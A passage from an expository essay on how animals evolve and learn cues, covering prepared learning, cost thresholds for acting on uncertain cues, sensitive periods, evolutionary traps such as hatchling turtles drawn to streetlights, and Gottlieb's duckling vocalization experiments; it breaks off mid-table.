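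In the environment where the flies evolved, it makes little difference whether selection changed their attention or their learning, because they use the right cue either way. The difference matters more in new situations. If selection had made the flies attend to odor in general, they would tend to rely on it even for a new danger that color predicted better.

Selection may not need to build a new learning mechanism for each case. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* treats prepared learning as ordinary associative learning that selection has tuned to make some associations form faster or last longer. The difference between an inborn cue and a learned one is then partly a matter of degree.

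The theory should also predict differences between wild species, according to *Experimental Evolution and Mechanisms for Prepared Learning* (2022). Flowers don't move, so a bat that feeds on nectar should rely on location, while a bat that hunts insects should rely more on the features of its prey. *“Prepared learning” in bats* reports that nectar-feeding bats can learn the location of food in one trial. But in one study they needed more than 5,000 trials to reach 85% accuracy in choosing the shape that marked food, because they couldn't ignore which side it was on.

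An insect-eating Natterer's bat showed the opposite bias after accidentally slipping into a round bowl of mealworms. When the experimenter later offered it the round bowl, now empty, and a square bowl full of live mealworms, it attacked the round one 20 times and the square one twice. Four other Natterer's bats later also learned to associate a shape with food. But the tasks were quite different, and bats that have fed in one way all their lives may have learned which cues to trust. The fly experiments are less natural, but they avoid that problem because the experimenters controlled the flies' history.

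### When to act on an uncertain cue

Even a reliable cue is sometimes wrong, so selection also has to settle how strong the evidence must be before an animal acts on it. Let $p$ be the probability that a food is poisonous, given everything the animal can perceive. Avoiding the food is a false alarm if it is safe, at cost $F$. Eating it is a miss if it is poisonous, at cost $M$. The expected cost of avoiding the food is $(1-p)F$, and the expected cost of eating it is $pM$, so avoidance pays when

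$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

If eating a poisonous food does 20 times as much harm as avoiding a safe one, the threshold for avoiding a food is a 1/21, or about 5%, chance that it is poisonous. An animal following this rule would avoid a food that was 90% likely to be safe. Most of the foods it avoided could be safe, and it would still be better off than an animal that waited for stronger evidence.

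The threshold depends on how much the animal loses from each mistake. If the animal is starving and loses 10 instead of 1 by avoiding a safe meal, the threshold rises to a third. The formula covers only the immediate consequences of a meal, but a small taste of a new food can be worth the risk if the animal learns whether the food is safe and can use that knowledge for the rest of its life.

The same formula applies to the second of the two imaginary bands, where a housemate had only a 17% chance of being a sibling. If mating with a sibling reduces fitness ten times as much as passing over an unrelated housemate, selection favors aversion when that chance is above 1/11, or about 9%, so 17% is enough. But by Hamilton's rule, if helping gives the recipient four times as much fitness as the helper loses, selection favors it only when the housemate is more than 50% likely to be a sibling.

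In 1989, H. Kern Reeve developed a more general version, a set of models called *acceptance thresholds*. An animal compares the individual in front of it with an internal template and accepts it if the difference is small enough. Wanted and unwanted individuals overlap in appearance or smell, so a stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects more kin. *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the best threshold depends on how often the animal meets each kind of individual and on the consequences of accepting or rejecting them.

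A guard bee at a hive entrance might meet a bee with an ambiguous smell that is twice as common among strangers as among nestmates (the numbers are again invented). If one arrival in ten is a stranger, the odds that this bee is a stranger are 1/9 × 2, or 2 to 9, which is a probability of 18%. If one arrival in three is a stranger, the odds are 1/2 × 2, which is a probability of 50%. If admitting a stranger does twice as much harm as turning away a nestmate, the guard should reject a bee when the probability that it is a stranger is above a third. It should therefore admit the bee in the first case and reject it in the second, although the smell is the same.

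Animals often adjust in the expected direction. Scharf and colleagues cite a study in which honeybees became more willing to accept both nestmates and strangers when nectar was plentiful and robbing did less harm. Of 361 papers that cited Reeve's models, 45 used them to make a prediction. The results matched the prediction in about 80% of those 45 papers, partly matched it in 11% and contradicted it in 9%.

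That record is good but narrower than it looks. More than three-quarters of the tests concerned one of the six models, and most of the literature is about insects. Reeve also co-wrote the review. Most of the evidence concerns animals adjusting their behavior as conditions change, which does not show that selection has set the threshold at its best value. Some failed predictions are hard to dismiss. For example, a stricter threshold should mean fewer wrong acceptances and more wrong rejections, but paper wasps living with a parasitic wasp made more errors of both kinds. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasites may have manipulated their hosts' recognition system, which Reeve's models do not account for.

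### When to stop learning

*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan in which a sensitive period can evolve because learning takes time. An animal may therefore stop learning even from useful experience. In the model, a young animal lives in one of two environments, say safe or dangerous, and does better with a different body in each. It inherits an estimate of which environment is more likely. At each step it can either observe a cue or build part of its body, but not both. Development ends after a fixed number of steps, and the animal's fitness depends on how well its body matches the environment.

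Suppose the inherited estimate is even odds of danger and each cue is right 80% of the time. A cue that indicates danger is four times as likely in a dangerous environment as in a safe one (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds of danger by four. After $n$ such cues, the odds are $4^n$ to 1.

| Agreeing observations | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
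| 2 | 16 to 1 | 94.1% |
| 3 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 4 | 256 to 1 | 99.6% |

The first observation adds 30 percentage points and the fourth adds about one. A fourth observation couldn't reverse the animal's conclusion, because a contrary cue would only bring the odds down from 64 to 1 to 16 to 1. It would take three contrary cues in a row to return them to even. Each further step of observation is also a step not used for building the right body. So the animal does best to observe first and then commit, and it is most sensitive to experience at the start of life.

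*A case for environmental statistics of early-life effects* explains that models of this kind do not assume a sensitive period. A sensitive period emerges when animals do best by giving early cues more influence than later ones. If later cues have no influence at all, the sensitive period is called a *critical period*.

The arithmetic also implies that animals of the same species should stop observing at different times. Three cues of 80% reliability all agree only 52% of the time. If two cues point one way and one the other, the odds are 4 to 1, and the animal has more reason to keep looking than one whose cues all agree. A strong inherited estimate can make looking less useful. If 95% of an animal's ancestors lived in danger, the odds of danger start at 19 to 1, and two cues of safety in a row would still leave danger slightly more likely. When experience is this unlikely to change the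 decision, the animal may do best to skip observation and start building, which amounts to a fixed response.

These calculations treat each observation as independent, but a chick that sees the same wrong object three times from the same spot gets much less evidence than three independent observations would provide. Varied views of its mother would provide more evidence, and so would hearing her call.

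More recent models drop some of the original assumptions. *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies* (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2021) examines when selection would favor a sensitive period later in development, such as in adolescence, if cues become more or less reliable as the animal grows. Selection might favor a later period when later cues are more reliable. If early cues are right 60% of the time, each multiplies the odds by 1.5, and five that agree multiply them by about 7.6. A single later cue that is right 90% of the time multiplies them by nine, so an animal that committed itself early would miss its best evidence.

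The same team then modeled an environment that changes during development (Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan, 2022, *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*). In this model the animal gives up nothing to receive cues, and it gradually adjusts its body as it receives them. Early evidence still counts for more in some conditions, but selection doesn't favor ignoring later evidence entirely.

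Old evidence becomes less reliable when the environment can change. Suppose there is a 10% chance at each step that a safe environment becomes dangerous or the reverse. An animal that is 98.5% sure of its surroundings after three observations can be only 89% sure one step later and 81% sure after two, if it observes nothing new. By then, the three observations together are about as informative as a single new one.

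The flexible imprinting of chicks is loosely consistent with these models. The fostered sheep and goats are harder to explain, because only the females revised their mate preferences. The models could account for this if new evidence had been more useful to females, but nobody has shown that it was.

In *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*, Frankenhuis and Walasek (2019) say researchers know a lot about how sensitive periods work in the brain but little about how they evolved. For example, knowing that a thyroid hormone opens the chick's sensitive period doesn't explain why the period opens when it does.

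### How much selection this takes

All these models describe where selection ends up after it has had enough time. The animal's inherited estimate has to match how common each environment was, and its trust in a cue has to match how reliable the cue was. Both requirements assume that the relevant conditions followed much the same pattern for many generations, though that pattern can include change, as when the best action differs in 30% of generations.

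A rough calculation gives a sense of the time involved. Suppose an inherited bias gives its carriers 1% more surviving offspring, and one animal in a thousand has it. Ignoring chance and the complications of sexual inheritance, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation:

$$\frac{1}{999} \times 1.01^{\,t} = 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad t = \frac{\ln 999}{\ln 1.01} \approx 694$$

The bias takes about 700 generations to reach half the population, which for people would be more than 17,000 years. With a 20% advantage, it takes 38 generations.

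The fly experiments produced results in 30 or 40 generations partly because selection was severe. The experimenters threw away eggs laid on the wrong surface, so a fly could lose many offspring through a single bad choice. Selection probably didn't depend on new mutations either. Versace takes the quick response to selection in flies, rats and honeybees as a sign that natural populations already contain a lot of inherited variation in learning. The experiments show that selection can build in a bias when the pressure is strong and the variation already exists, but they provide little evidence about how weak the pressure can be.

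Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, call the literature of experiments that directly test the evolution of learning "still small" and point out that models define change differently. Comparing living species instead is difficult because researchers must guess at past conditions that they often can't know.

For most cues in wild animals and people, nobody has measured the quantities used in the models. No one knows how often the children who grew up together in early human bands were siblings, or how much it harmed a lost chick to follow the wrong bird. Without these measurements, researchers can easily fit a model to whatever an animal does. A sensitive period that ends late could mean that early cues were unreliable, that the environment often changed, or that waiting did little harm. Unless researchers measure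 at least some of these separately, they can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing that an animal goes on learning late.

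## When do evolved cues lead animals astray?

A sudden environmental change can turn a reliable cue into an evolutionary trap, where animals that still respond to the cue survive or reproduce less. Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002) coined the term in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* for cases where people caused the change. When the cue guides an animal's choice of where to live, the trap is called an *ecological trap*.

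Traps can also involve food and mates. For example, a Cuban tree frog tried to eat a Christmas light (National Geographic, 2013, reporting on the review *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* by Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013).

Robertson and Blumstein (2019) use the word *trap* more strictly, only for the worst mismatches, in which the most harmful option carries the cues that used to mark the best one, so animals may actively prefer it. Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps and an Evaluation of Existing Evidence*, call this a *severe trap*. In their *equal-preference trap*, animals can't tell the worse habitat from the better one and settle in both. Severe traps probably do more damage, because they also draw animals out of good habitat.

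### Light on the beach

Sea turtles usually hatch at night and have to cross the beach before predators or dehydration kill them. The National Wildlife Federation's *Hope for sea turtles amid wildlife friendly lighting ordinances* (2025) explains that hatchlings crawl toward the brightest horizon. On an unlit beach, this is the horizon over the sea, which reflects moonlight and starlight. Streetlamps and buildings can make the land look brighter than the water.

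McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, analyzed hatchling tracks on a heavily developed stretch of Florida's Gulf coast from 2018 to 2023. Hatchlings emerged from 1,048 nests, and at 377 of these (36%) at least five went astray. On average, 54% of the hatchlings from those 377 nests did so, and 39% of the strays eventually reached the water. If the nests were of similar size, roughly a fifth of all hatchlings lost their way and about 12% never reached the sea:

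$$0.36 \times 0.54 \approx 0.19, \qquad 0.19 \times (1 - 0.39) \approx 0.12$$

The true figures may be a little higher, since the study didn't count nests where fewer than five hatchlings strayed. Even so, about four in five hatchlings on this coast found their way. A cue can be right that often and still lead many animals to their deaths. Nobody knows the total for Florida. The director of the Sea Turtle Conservancy told the National Wildlife Federation that it was probably well over 100,000 hatchlings a year, while the state wildlife agency (FWC) says only that it is in the thousands in *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior*.

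The problem here is the cue's validity. Hatchlings respond to light as they always have, and the response still works on dark beaches. It also works better under a bright moon, probably because artificial lights then stand out less. People can therefore restore the cue's validity without changing the turtles. Florida recommends shielded lamps that give off amber or red light, which attracts hatchlings less, but McNally and colleagues report that few property owners have installed them. Screens that block the light might also help. Hatchlings went astray from five of the 23 nests with such screens (22%, against 36% of the other nests), but 23 nests are too few to show whether the screens made a difference.

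### Stronger than the natural stimulus

Adult mayflies often have only a day or two to mate and lay their eggs on water before they die. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics watched six species near Budapest swarm over a dry road beside their home stream and lay their eggs on it (*Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, 1998). A female carries 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and any she lays on the road die.

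To identify the cue, the researchers laid sheets of different materials on the road and counted how many mayflies landed on a patch ten centimeters square in half a minute. At the busiest moment, 166 landed on shiny black plastic and none on shiny white plastic or aluminum foil. They also measured the *polarization* of the reflected light, which is the degree to which its waves vibrate in a single direction. Light reflected from a water surface vibrates mostly horizontally.

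| Surface | Brightness (foil = 100%) | Polarization | Mayflies landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiny black plastic | 23% | 55% | Many |
| Dry asphalt | 26% | 31% | Many, though not counted |
| Slightly shiny black cloth | 18% | 15% | A few |
| Matt black cloth | 24% | 9% | Almost none |
| Shiny white plastic | 98% | 8% | Almost none |
| Aluminum foil | 100% | 3% | Almost none |

Darkness can't explain the landings, because the matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic. Neither can warmth, because all the sheets were at the same temperature. The mayflies ignored the black plastic when the researchers held it upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontal.

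The road's reflections were also more uniform than the stream's, which were broken up by ripples, stones and shade. Robertson and Hutto therefore count asphalt as a *supernormal stimulus*, which triggers a stronger response than the natural object does. This is plausible, but the landing counts compared artificial surfaces only with each other, not with the stream.

The zoologist Niko Tinbergen made supernormal stimuli famous in the mid-twentieth century. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on their parent's bill to get food. Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck found that a thin red rod with white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Tinbergen also described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of their own.

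Male Australian jewel beetles also mistake beer bottles for females. Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle* reports that in 1981 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males flying a meter or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females. Two of the males landed on a brown 375 ml bottle and tried to mate with it. The mistake can be fatal because ants attack the males while they are on the bottle, according to National Geographic's *Jewel beetles misplaced affection has deadly consequences*. But Gwynne and Rentz saw only a handful of beetles try to mate with bottles, and their observations don't show that bottles reduced the number of young.

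A simple explanation for such preferences is that there was no selection to limit them. If every large, brown, shiny object a male met was a female, a rule like "the larger and shinier, the better" did no harm, and an upper limit would have brought no benefit. The rule still works among real females but fails for objects outside their natural range of size and shininess.

### Cuckoos and the nest rule

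Unlike the roads and bottles that attract insects, cuckoos can evolve to exploit their hosts more effectively. A common cuckoo lays an egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The young cuckoo pushes out the other eggs and chicks. The warblers, following the rule "treat anything in my nest as kin", feed it until it is several times their size. It gets enough food partly by calling so rapidly that it sounds like a whole brood.

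The validity of the nest rule therefore depends on how many cuckoos are around. At Wicken Fen in eastern England, cuckoos parasitized 26% of reed warbler nests in 1985, but only 2% to 6% from 1995 to 1997.

Many hosts have evolved a second check, inspecting their eggs and throwing out odd ones. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that mistaking a parasite's egg for one's own is so harmful that birds may respond to small details of size or shell pattern. Cuckoos have in turn evolved eggs that look like their hosts'.

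Inspecting eggs is risky too, since a host can throw out its own egg by mistake. Michael Brooke, Nick Davies and David Noble tested the Wicken Fen warblers with model eggs that didn't match their own. The warblers rejected them at 75% of nests in the mid-1980s but at only 25% in 1997, after cuckoos had become scarce. The researchers thought this decline was too fast for genetic change alone, so the birds were probably adjusting their behavior to the risk of cuckoos.

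Warblers that reject a mismatched egg will still feed a chick that looks nothing like their own. In 1993, the biologist Arnon Lotem suggested that this is because learning to recognize chicks can harm the host. If a host learned what its chicks look like from its first brood, and that brood was a lone cuckoo, it would reject its own chicks for the rest of its life.

A simplified version of the argument shows how serious this is. Let a host have $n$ broods in its life, and let cuckoos take over a fraction $q$ of them. A host that recognizes and abandons a cuckoo chick may have time to breed again, which recovers a fraction $s$ of the lost brood. The average number of successful broods is then

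$$\text{accepting every chick: } n(1-q)$$

$$\text{learning from the first brood: } (1-q)\left[1 + (n-1)(1-q+qs)\right]$$

Because $s$ can't be more than 1, the part in square brackets can't be more than $n$, so a host that learns never raises more broods than one that accepts every chick. With four broods, 10% parasitism and half a brood recovered each time, a host that accepts every chick raises 3.6 broods and one that learns raises about 3.5. Eggs are different because a cuckoo's egg usually lies beside some of the host's own, so the host can learn what its own eggs look like even from a parasitized first clutch.

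The argument applies only to hosts that learn from their first brood. Superb fairy-wrens in Australia abandon about 40% of nests that contain a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick, partly because the chick is alone in the nest, and their own chicks seldom are.

### Cranes raised by the wrong parents

Hand-reared birds often learn the wrong template. Tex, a whooping crane that hatched at a Texas zoo in 1966 and grew up with people, courted men and ignored male cranes. Her species was close to extinction, so the biologist George Archibald spent several breeding seasons dancing with her to get her to lay. She was artificially inseminated, and one of her eggs hatched in 1982.

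Using another species as foster parents created a similar problem. From 1975 to 1988, wildlife managers put 289 whooping crane eggs into the nests of wild sandhill cranes in Idaho. About 85 of the chicks survived long enough to fly, and they learned to migrate with their foster parents. None of them paired with another whooping crane, but one mated with a sandhill crane and produced a hybrid. Much the same happened to the male sheep and goats raised by mothers of the other species, though the scarcity of whooping cranes may have contributed to the cranes' failure to pair.

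In later programs, keepers hid their human appearance from the chicks by wearing baggy white costumes, staying silent and feeding them with a puppet shaped like an adult crane's head. Cranes from these programs did pair with each other after release, but those in Wisconsin raised few chicks. In 2016 the US Fish and Wildlife Service began to favor having captive cranes rear the young instead, partly because it suspected that costumed keepers couldn't teach chicks everything a parent would.

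In a pen or foster nest, the cue misleads a young crane because the large moving thing that brings food belongs to the wrong species. The resulting preference persists after release, so the crane is drawn to the wrong species when it needs a mate. The new surroundings aren't the cause, since the crane is back in the kind of place where its ancestors evolved.

### Why some animals escape

The persistence that protects a correct preference from bad experiences also keeps a wrong one from being corrected. In the Taiwanese minor marriages, for example, years of pressure to have children didn't remove couples' mistaken lack of interest in each other. Persistence can also carry an error into the next generation. *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) modeled animals living in a network of habitat patches and found that a preference for habitat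 like the one they grew up in magnified the effects of traps. This is probably because survivors from a bad patch look for another like it.

An animal can learn to escape an evolutionary trap only if it survives the mistake and notices the result. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* points out that many traps don't allow this. A hatchling turtle crosses the beach only once, so it has no second crossing on which to correct a mistake. A frog that lays its eggs in a pond often leaves before the pond dries up, so it never finds out that its tadpoles died.

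Learning can even create a trap. Gannets learn to follow fishing boats for discarded fish, which is easy food for the adults but unsuitable for their chicks. The adults get food every time, so they have no reason to stop.

Northern quolls, small marsupial predators in Australia, attack cane toads, a poisonous species that people introduced in 1935, and a large toad can kill them. Taste aversion could correct this mistake because a small toad may only make a quoll ill, and quolls that survive one go on to avoid large toads as well. Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine used this aversion to train captive quolls, feeding them small dead toads that contained a nausea-inducing drug. After release, these quolls survived longer than untrained ones.

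Red-bellied black snakes seem to have escaped the same danger by evolving. Ben Phillips and Shine found that snakes from areas with toads refused to eat them and tolerated more toad poison than snakes from toad-free areas. Snakes that had never met a toad didn't learn to avoid them in the laboratory, so the difference is probably inherited, and it arose in fewer than 23 generations. Selection was severe, and some snakes were presumably already less inclined to eat toads, much as the flies in the learning experiments already varied in ways that selection could act on.

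Strong selection doesn't always change a harmful preference. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites kept preferring cucumber to tomato, even though that choice became harmful during the experiment.

Schlaepfer and colleagues warn that a population can go extinct if its numbers fall too low before it adapts. Suppose adaptation takes 23 generations and a population starts at 10,000. If it shrinks by 10% per generation, nearly 900 animals are left, but if it shrinks by 30%, only about three are. In the model in *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps*, a trap was more likely to cause extinction when people had degraded existing habitat than when they had added new, bad habitat. This makes sense because adding bad habitat leaves the good habitat in place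 for animals that choose it.

### How often do crude cues fail?

No one has a good estimate of how common evolutionary traps are. *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* (2016) calls them increasingly common, which is plausible because people are changing the environment quickly. But Robertson and Hutto found 45 papers that claimed to show an ecological trap or were cited as showing one, and only five met their criteria. A study had to show that animals liked the worse habitat at least as much as the better one, and that they survived or reproduced less well in it. Only eight of the 45 measured preference adequately. Another 18 inferred preference from how crowded each habitat was, which can mislead because dominant animals may push weaker ones out of the best places.

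Two newer reviews reached different conclusions. Stinson and Pejchar (2017) reviewed how birds fare among introduced plants and found evidence of traps in 39% of the articles that tested for them. *What do we know (and need to know) about the role of urban habitats* (2021) combined 646 measurements from 38 papers on 29 species. Overall, urban areas worked more as safe habitat than as traps, but the results varied widely and partly depended on how researchers measured preference and fitness.

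The famous successes can't supply the missing rate, because people chose them for working. Imprinting, taste aversion and sibling avoidance are well known partly because they seem to do their job. If writers only pick cues that work, then ten out of ten of their examples will work whether 90% of all crude cues do or only 10%. The examples are equally likely either way, so they give no reason to prefer one figure to the other. If someone had instead drawn ten cues at random and found that all of them worked, the result would favor the higher figure by a factor of

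$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.1}\right)^{10} \approx 3.5 \text{ billion}$$

Evolution also filters the cases we can study, because lineages whose cues failed badly enough died out. Even for the famous cues, the best experiments made them misfire, as when chicks followed a red box or rats avoided saccharin after X-rays. Such experiments show what the cue is but don't measure how often it is right in the wild.

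Research on traps has the opposite bias, because researchers are more likely to publish on cues that fail, such as those that lead beetles to mate with bottles, than on cues that work. A fair estimate of how often cues fail would need a list of cues chosen before anyone knew how they had turned out. The urban studies come closer to this than most because they include species that do well, but they can't include species that disappeared when the town was built.

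## Which features of the environment and the learner make a cue hold?

The successes and failures so far suggest nine conditions that might make a proxy cue hold. A case counts against a condition if the cue worked without the condition or failed despite it.

| Candidate condition | A case in favor | A case against | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causal process ties the cue to the target | Maternal care keeps siblings together | The sea still reflects moonlight, but hatchling turtles crawl toward streetlamps | Validity and transfer |
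| Nobody profits from faking the cue | Cuckoos exploit the nest rule | Nobody gains when mayflies lay eggs on asphalt | Validity and transfer |
| Adult life resembles the developmental environment | Cranes that grew up with people courted people | Taiwanese couples married into their childhood home, and their lack of interest was still a mistake | Validity and transfer |
| A coarse bias selects the experience and learning fills in the detail | Chicks approach animals, then learn one hen's features | Turtles on dark beaches find the sea without learning anything | Validity, where the target differs between individuals |
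| The learner considers only a narrow class of cues | Rats link illness to flavor over long delays | Chicks can imprint on boxes, balls and walls, but normally learn their mother | Speed of learning |
| The cue arrives before the learner can influence or seek it out | Children don't choose who shares their home | Chicks seek out new views of what they are learning | Nothing consistently |
| A second cue takes over when the first is missing | Years together can replace the maternal cue | Rats manage with flavor alone | How many targets the animal catches |
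| Errors are cheap in one direction | A rat loses little by avoiding safe food | A wrong turn can kill a turtle, but its cue works on dark beaches | How valid the cue has to be |
| The preference settles and resists later experience | Chicks trained for an hour keep their preference after seeing a rival object | Most parent birds stop recognizing their grown young, at no cost | Persistence |

None of the nine conditions is strictly necessary and sufficient. This is a weak result, because a condition can matter a great deal without being either. The table also doesn't show which conditions matter most, because most of the successes meet several at once.

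### What keeps a cue valid

A cue holds only if something makes it occur together with its target. Siblings share a home because one mother looks after them both, and a flavor can signal poison because the two are in the same mouthful.

But a causal tie protects a cue only where little else produces that cue. In several of the failures, the original process was still running when something else began to produce the same cue. Reed warblers still laid eggs in their own nests, and the sea was still brighter than the dunes. The same thing happened in the second imaginary band, where shared childcare made the cue less valid without loosening the tie between siblings.

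Mimics threaten a cue more than accidental triggers do because they can evolve better fakes, as cuckoos do. Hosts can respond by evolving cues that are harder to copy. *Baby Birds Learn Calls From Their Mothers While Still in the Egg* (Leonard, 2016) describes fairywren mothers that call softly to their eggs. The chicks learn parts of the call before they hatch and repeat them afterwards, which may help the parents tell their own chicks from cuckoos. *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?*, a 2025 review, describes the call as a vocal "password". It can't be very secure, since superb fairywrens still accept most bronze-cuckoo chicks.

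The condition about adult life combines two requirements. An animal's early surroundings have to resemble the ancestral ones for it to learn the right thing, and its later surroundings have to resemble the early ones for what it learned to stay useful. The hand-reared cranes failed the first requirement, since their problem began in childhood, not after release. The Taiwanese couples show the difference more clearly because they met the second requirement but not the first. Their adult life closely resembled their childhood, with the same house and the same people, but their childhood had paired them with the wrong person.

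They only have to do so in the respects that matter, which are hard to know in advance. For mole-rats, new littermates mattered but a new tunnel system did not. Sometimes nobody suspects that an input matters until an experimenter removes it.

### The duckling's own voice

A mallard hen calls her newly hatched ducklings out of the nest. Incubator-hatched ducklings that have never heard a hen still prefer to approach a loudspeaker playing a mallard's call over one playing a wood duck's. The psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings start calling before they hatch, and wondered whether this preference, which looks like an inborn template, depends on hearing their own calls.

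In *Experiential Canalization of Behavioral Development*, Gottlieb (1991) reports that mallard ducklings listen for a rhythm of about four notes per second, and wood ducklings for a falling pitch around 1,200 hertz. The ducklings' own calls contain the same features in an abstract form. When Gottlieb kept ducklings from hearing themselves or their siblings, they lost their selectivity for their own species' maternal call.

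That result alone could mean that silencing an embryo harms it in some general way. To address this, Gottlieb (1982), in *Development of species identification in ducklings*, played recordings of the embryonic call at different speeds. A normal duckling prefers the hen's call at its natural rate of 3.7 notes per second.

| What the duckling heard | Preference for the hen's normal call |
|---|---|
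| No calls | Absent |
| The embryonic call at 2.1 notes per second | Absent |
| The embryonic call at 5.8 notes per second | Absent |
| The embryonic call at 4 notes per second | Present, but only after a 48-hour delay |
| The embryonic call at all three rates | Present 24 hours after hatching |

A recording at the right speed restored the preference, so a general injury can't explain its loss. Recordings at the wrong speeds didn't restore it, so the embryos needed more than just any noise. Besides the right rhythm, they had to hear the call's characteristic changes in pitch.

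Muted mallard embryos could also learn another species' call. Gottlieb (1987), in *Development of species identification in ducklings. XIII*, played them a chicken's or a wood duck's maternal call between days 24 and 26 of incubation, and they came to prefer whichever call they had heard. They were most susceptible during a period of about 18 hours, within the two days when embryos normally need to hear themselves.

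In those tests, the ducklings chose between chicken and wood duck calls. Gottlieb said he didn't expect a foreign call to win against the mallard's, but when he tested this, muted ducklings could come to prefer the foreign call. Hearing the embryonic call prevented this. The duckling's voice therefore tunes the bird to the right call and also makes it harder to mislead.

The protection is only partial. *Stimulus Contingency and the Malleability of Species-Typical Auditory Preferences in Northern Bobwhite* (Harshaw, Tourgeman and Lickliter, 2008) reports that hearing a chicken's call for 11 to 30 hours disrupted the preference even in ducklings that could vocalize, though the preference shifted completely only in muted ducklings. It also cites a later experiment by Gottlieb in which ducklings that heard a chicken's call over several days came to prefer it if they lived with other ducklings,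 but not if they lived alone. Ducklings normally live with others, so this result fits poorly with the idea that normal experience keeps development on course.

Visual imprinting in ducklings also depends on social contact. In *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting of species-specific maternal preferences* (Lickliter and Gottlieb, 1985), day-old mallards followed a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. Over the next two days, they preferred her to a stuffed redhead, another kind of duck, only if they had been free to interact with their siblings. Lickliter and Gottlieb found in *Social specificity* (1988) that the companions also had to be mallards.

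A duckling's own voice is a good guide to its mother's because both birds are mallards, and an embryo in a normal nest can hardly avoid hearing itself. Ducklings therefore didn't need a preference for their mother's voice that could develop in silence, and apparently none evolved.

### Canalization and expected experience

The biologist C. H. Waddington used *canalization* to mean development that reaches its usual result despite disturbances. He pictured a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. If a small push moves it up the side of a valley, it rolls back. Waddington thought genes shaped the valleys. Gottlieb complains that the picture is only a metaphor and doesn't explain what returns the ball to its path. He also argues that ordinary experience helps shape the valleys.

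The philosopher Ariew proposes that a trait is innate to the degree that its development is canalized. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) lists this among several accounts of innateness, all of which have problems. One difficulty is that whether a trait counts as innate can depend on which disturbance someone tests. The ducklings' preference, for example, develops even if they never hear a hen, but not if they never hear a duckling.

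Genes also matter. The Scientist's *Listen to the birdie* describes an experiment in which Kevin Long and colleagues created birds with brain tissue from both quail and chickens. The researchers compared the birds' responses to the two species' calls and traced the difference to a particular brain region. Inherited differences in that tissue evidently affect the response, even if the tissue also needs the right sounds to develop normally.

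Greenough, Black and Wallace (1987), in *Experience and Brain Development*, offer an explanation of why selection would rely on experience. They distinguish two ways a mammal's brain stores information from its surroundings. *Experience-expectant* development uses experience that every member of the species can count on, such as seeing edges and contrasts. *Experience-dependent* development stores information that differs between individuals, such as where to find food.

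The brain seems to prepare for expected experience by making too many connections between neurons, then keeping those that experience activates. When a kitten opens its eyes, somewhat fewer than half of the neurons in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the angle of a line or its direction of movement. After several weeks of normal sight, nearly all respond selectively to angle. In a kitten that sees no patterns, this selectivity fades, and the longer the deprivation lasts, the less the kitten recovers.

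A rival input can do more harm than the mere absence of an expected one. For example, closing one eye does more lasting damage than closing both. In young monkeys, connections from the two eyes at first overlap in the visual cortex. Normally both sets shrink back equally, but if one eye is shut, the open eye keeps much of the territory they had shared. The muted ducklings fit this pattern, since silence left them unselective while a chicken's call gave them the wrong preference. This is only an analogy, because the duckling experiments didn't examine connections in the brain.

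Greenough and colleagues argue that letting vision depend on experience is worth the risk, because the genes need only lay out a rough pattern, which experience can then refine further than the genes could alone. The risk is small while the experience is practically guaranteed, but it becomes large when an animal is raised in a laboratory, a zoo or any other place that doesn't guarantee it.

The coarse bias that guides an animal's learning may itself need experience to develop, which complicates the idea that animals start with the bias and learn the rest. In *Imprinting on time-structured acoustic stimuli in ducklings*, Monteiro, Hart and Kacelnik (2021) describe imprinting as a canalized process whose content depends on the newborn's circumstances. They found that day-old mallards strongly preferred sounds made from mallard calls over white noise, and they call this preference innate. Given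 Gottlieb's results, however, the preference may depend on experience if the ducklings could hear themselves in the egg.

### What the learner contributes

Attending to only a few cues helps a rat identify what made it ill, even after a long delay, but it doesn't make those cues valid. Mayflies, for example, mistake roads for rivers because they rely on so few cues.

Evidence from young birds mostly indicates that a cue is safer when the learner can affect it. *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings* suggests that ducklings learn what their mother looks like only after leaving the nest, by actively following her.

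Harshaw and colleagues tested the effect of control directly, in bobwhite quail. For five minutes, a loudspeaker played the maternal call of a different species, the Japanese quail, each time a day-old chick called. Other chicks heard the same calls on the same schedule but had no control over them. A day later, all the chicks chose between the two species' calls.

| Experience | Preferred bobwhite | Preferred Japanese quail | No preference |
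|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 4 | 8 |
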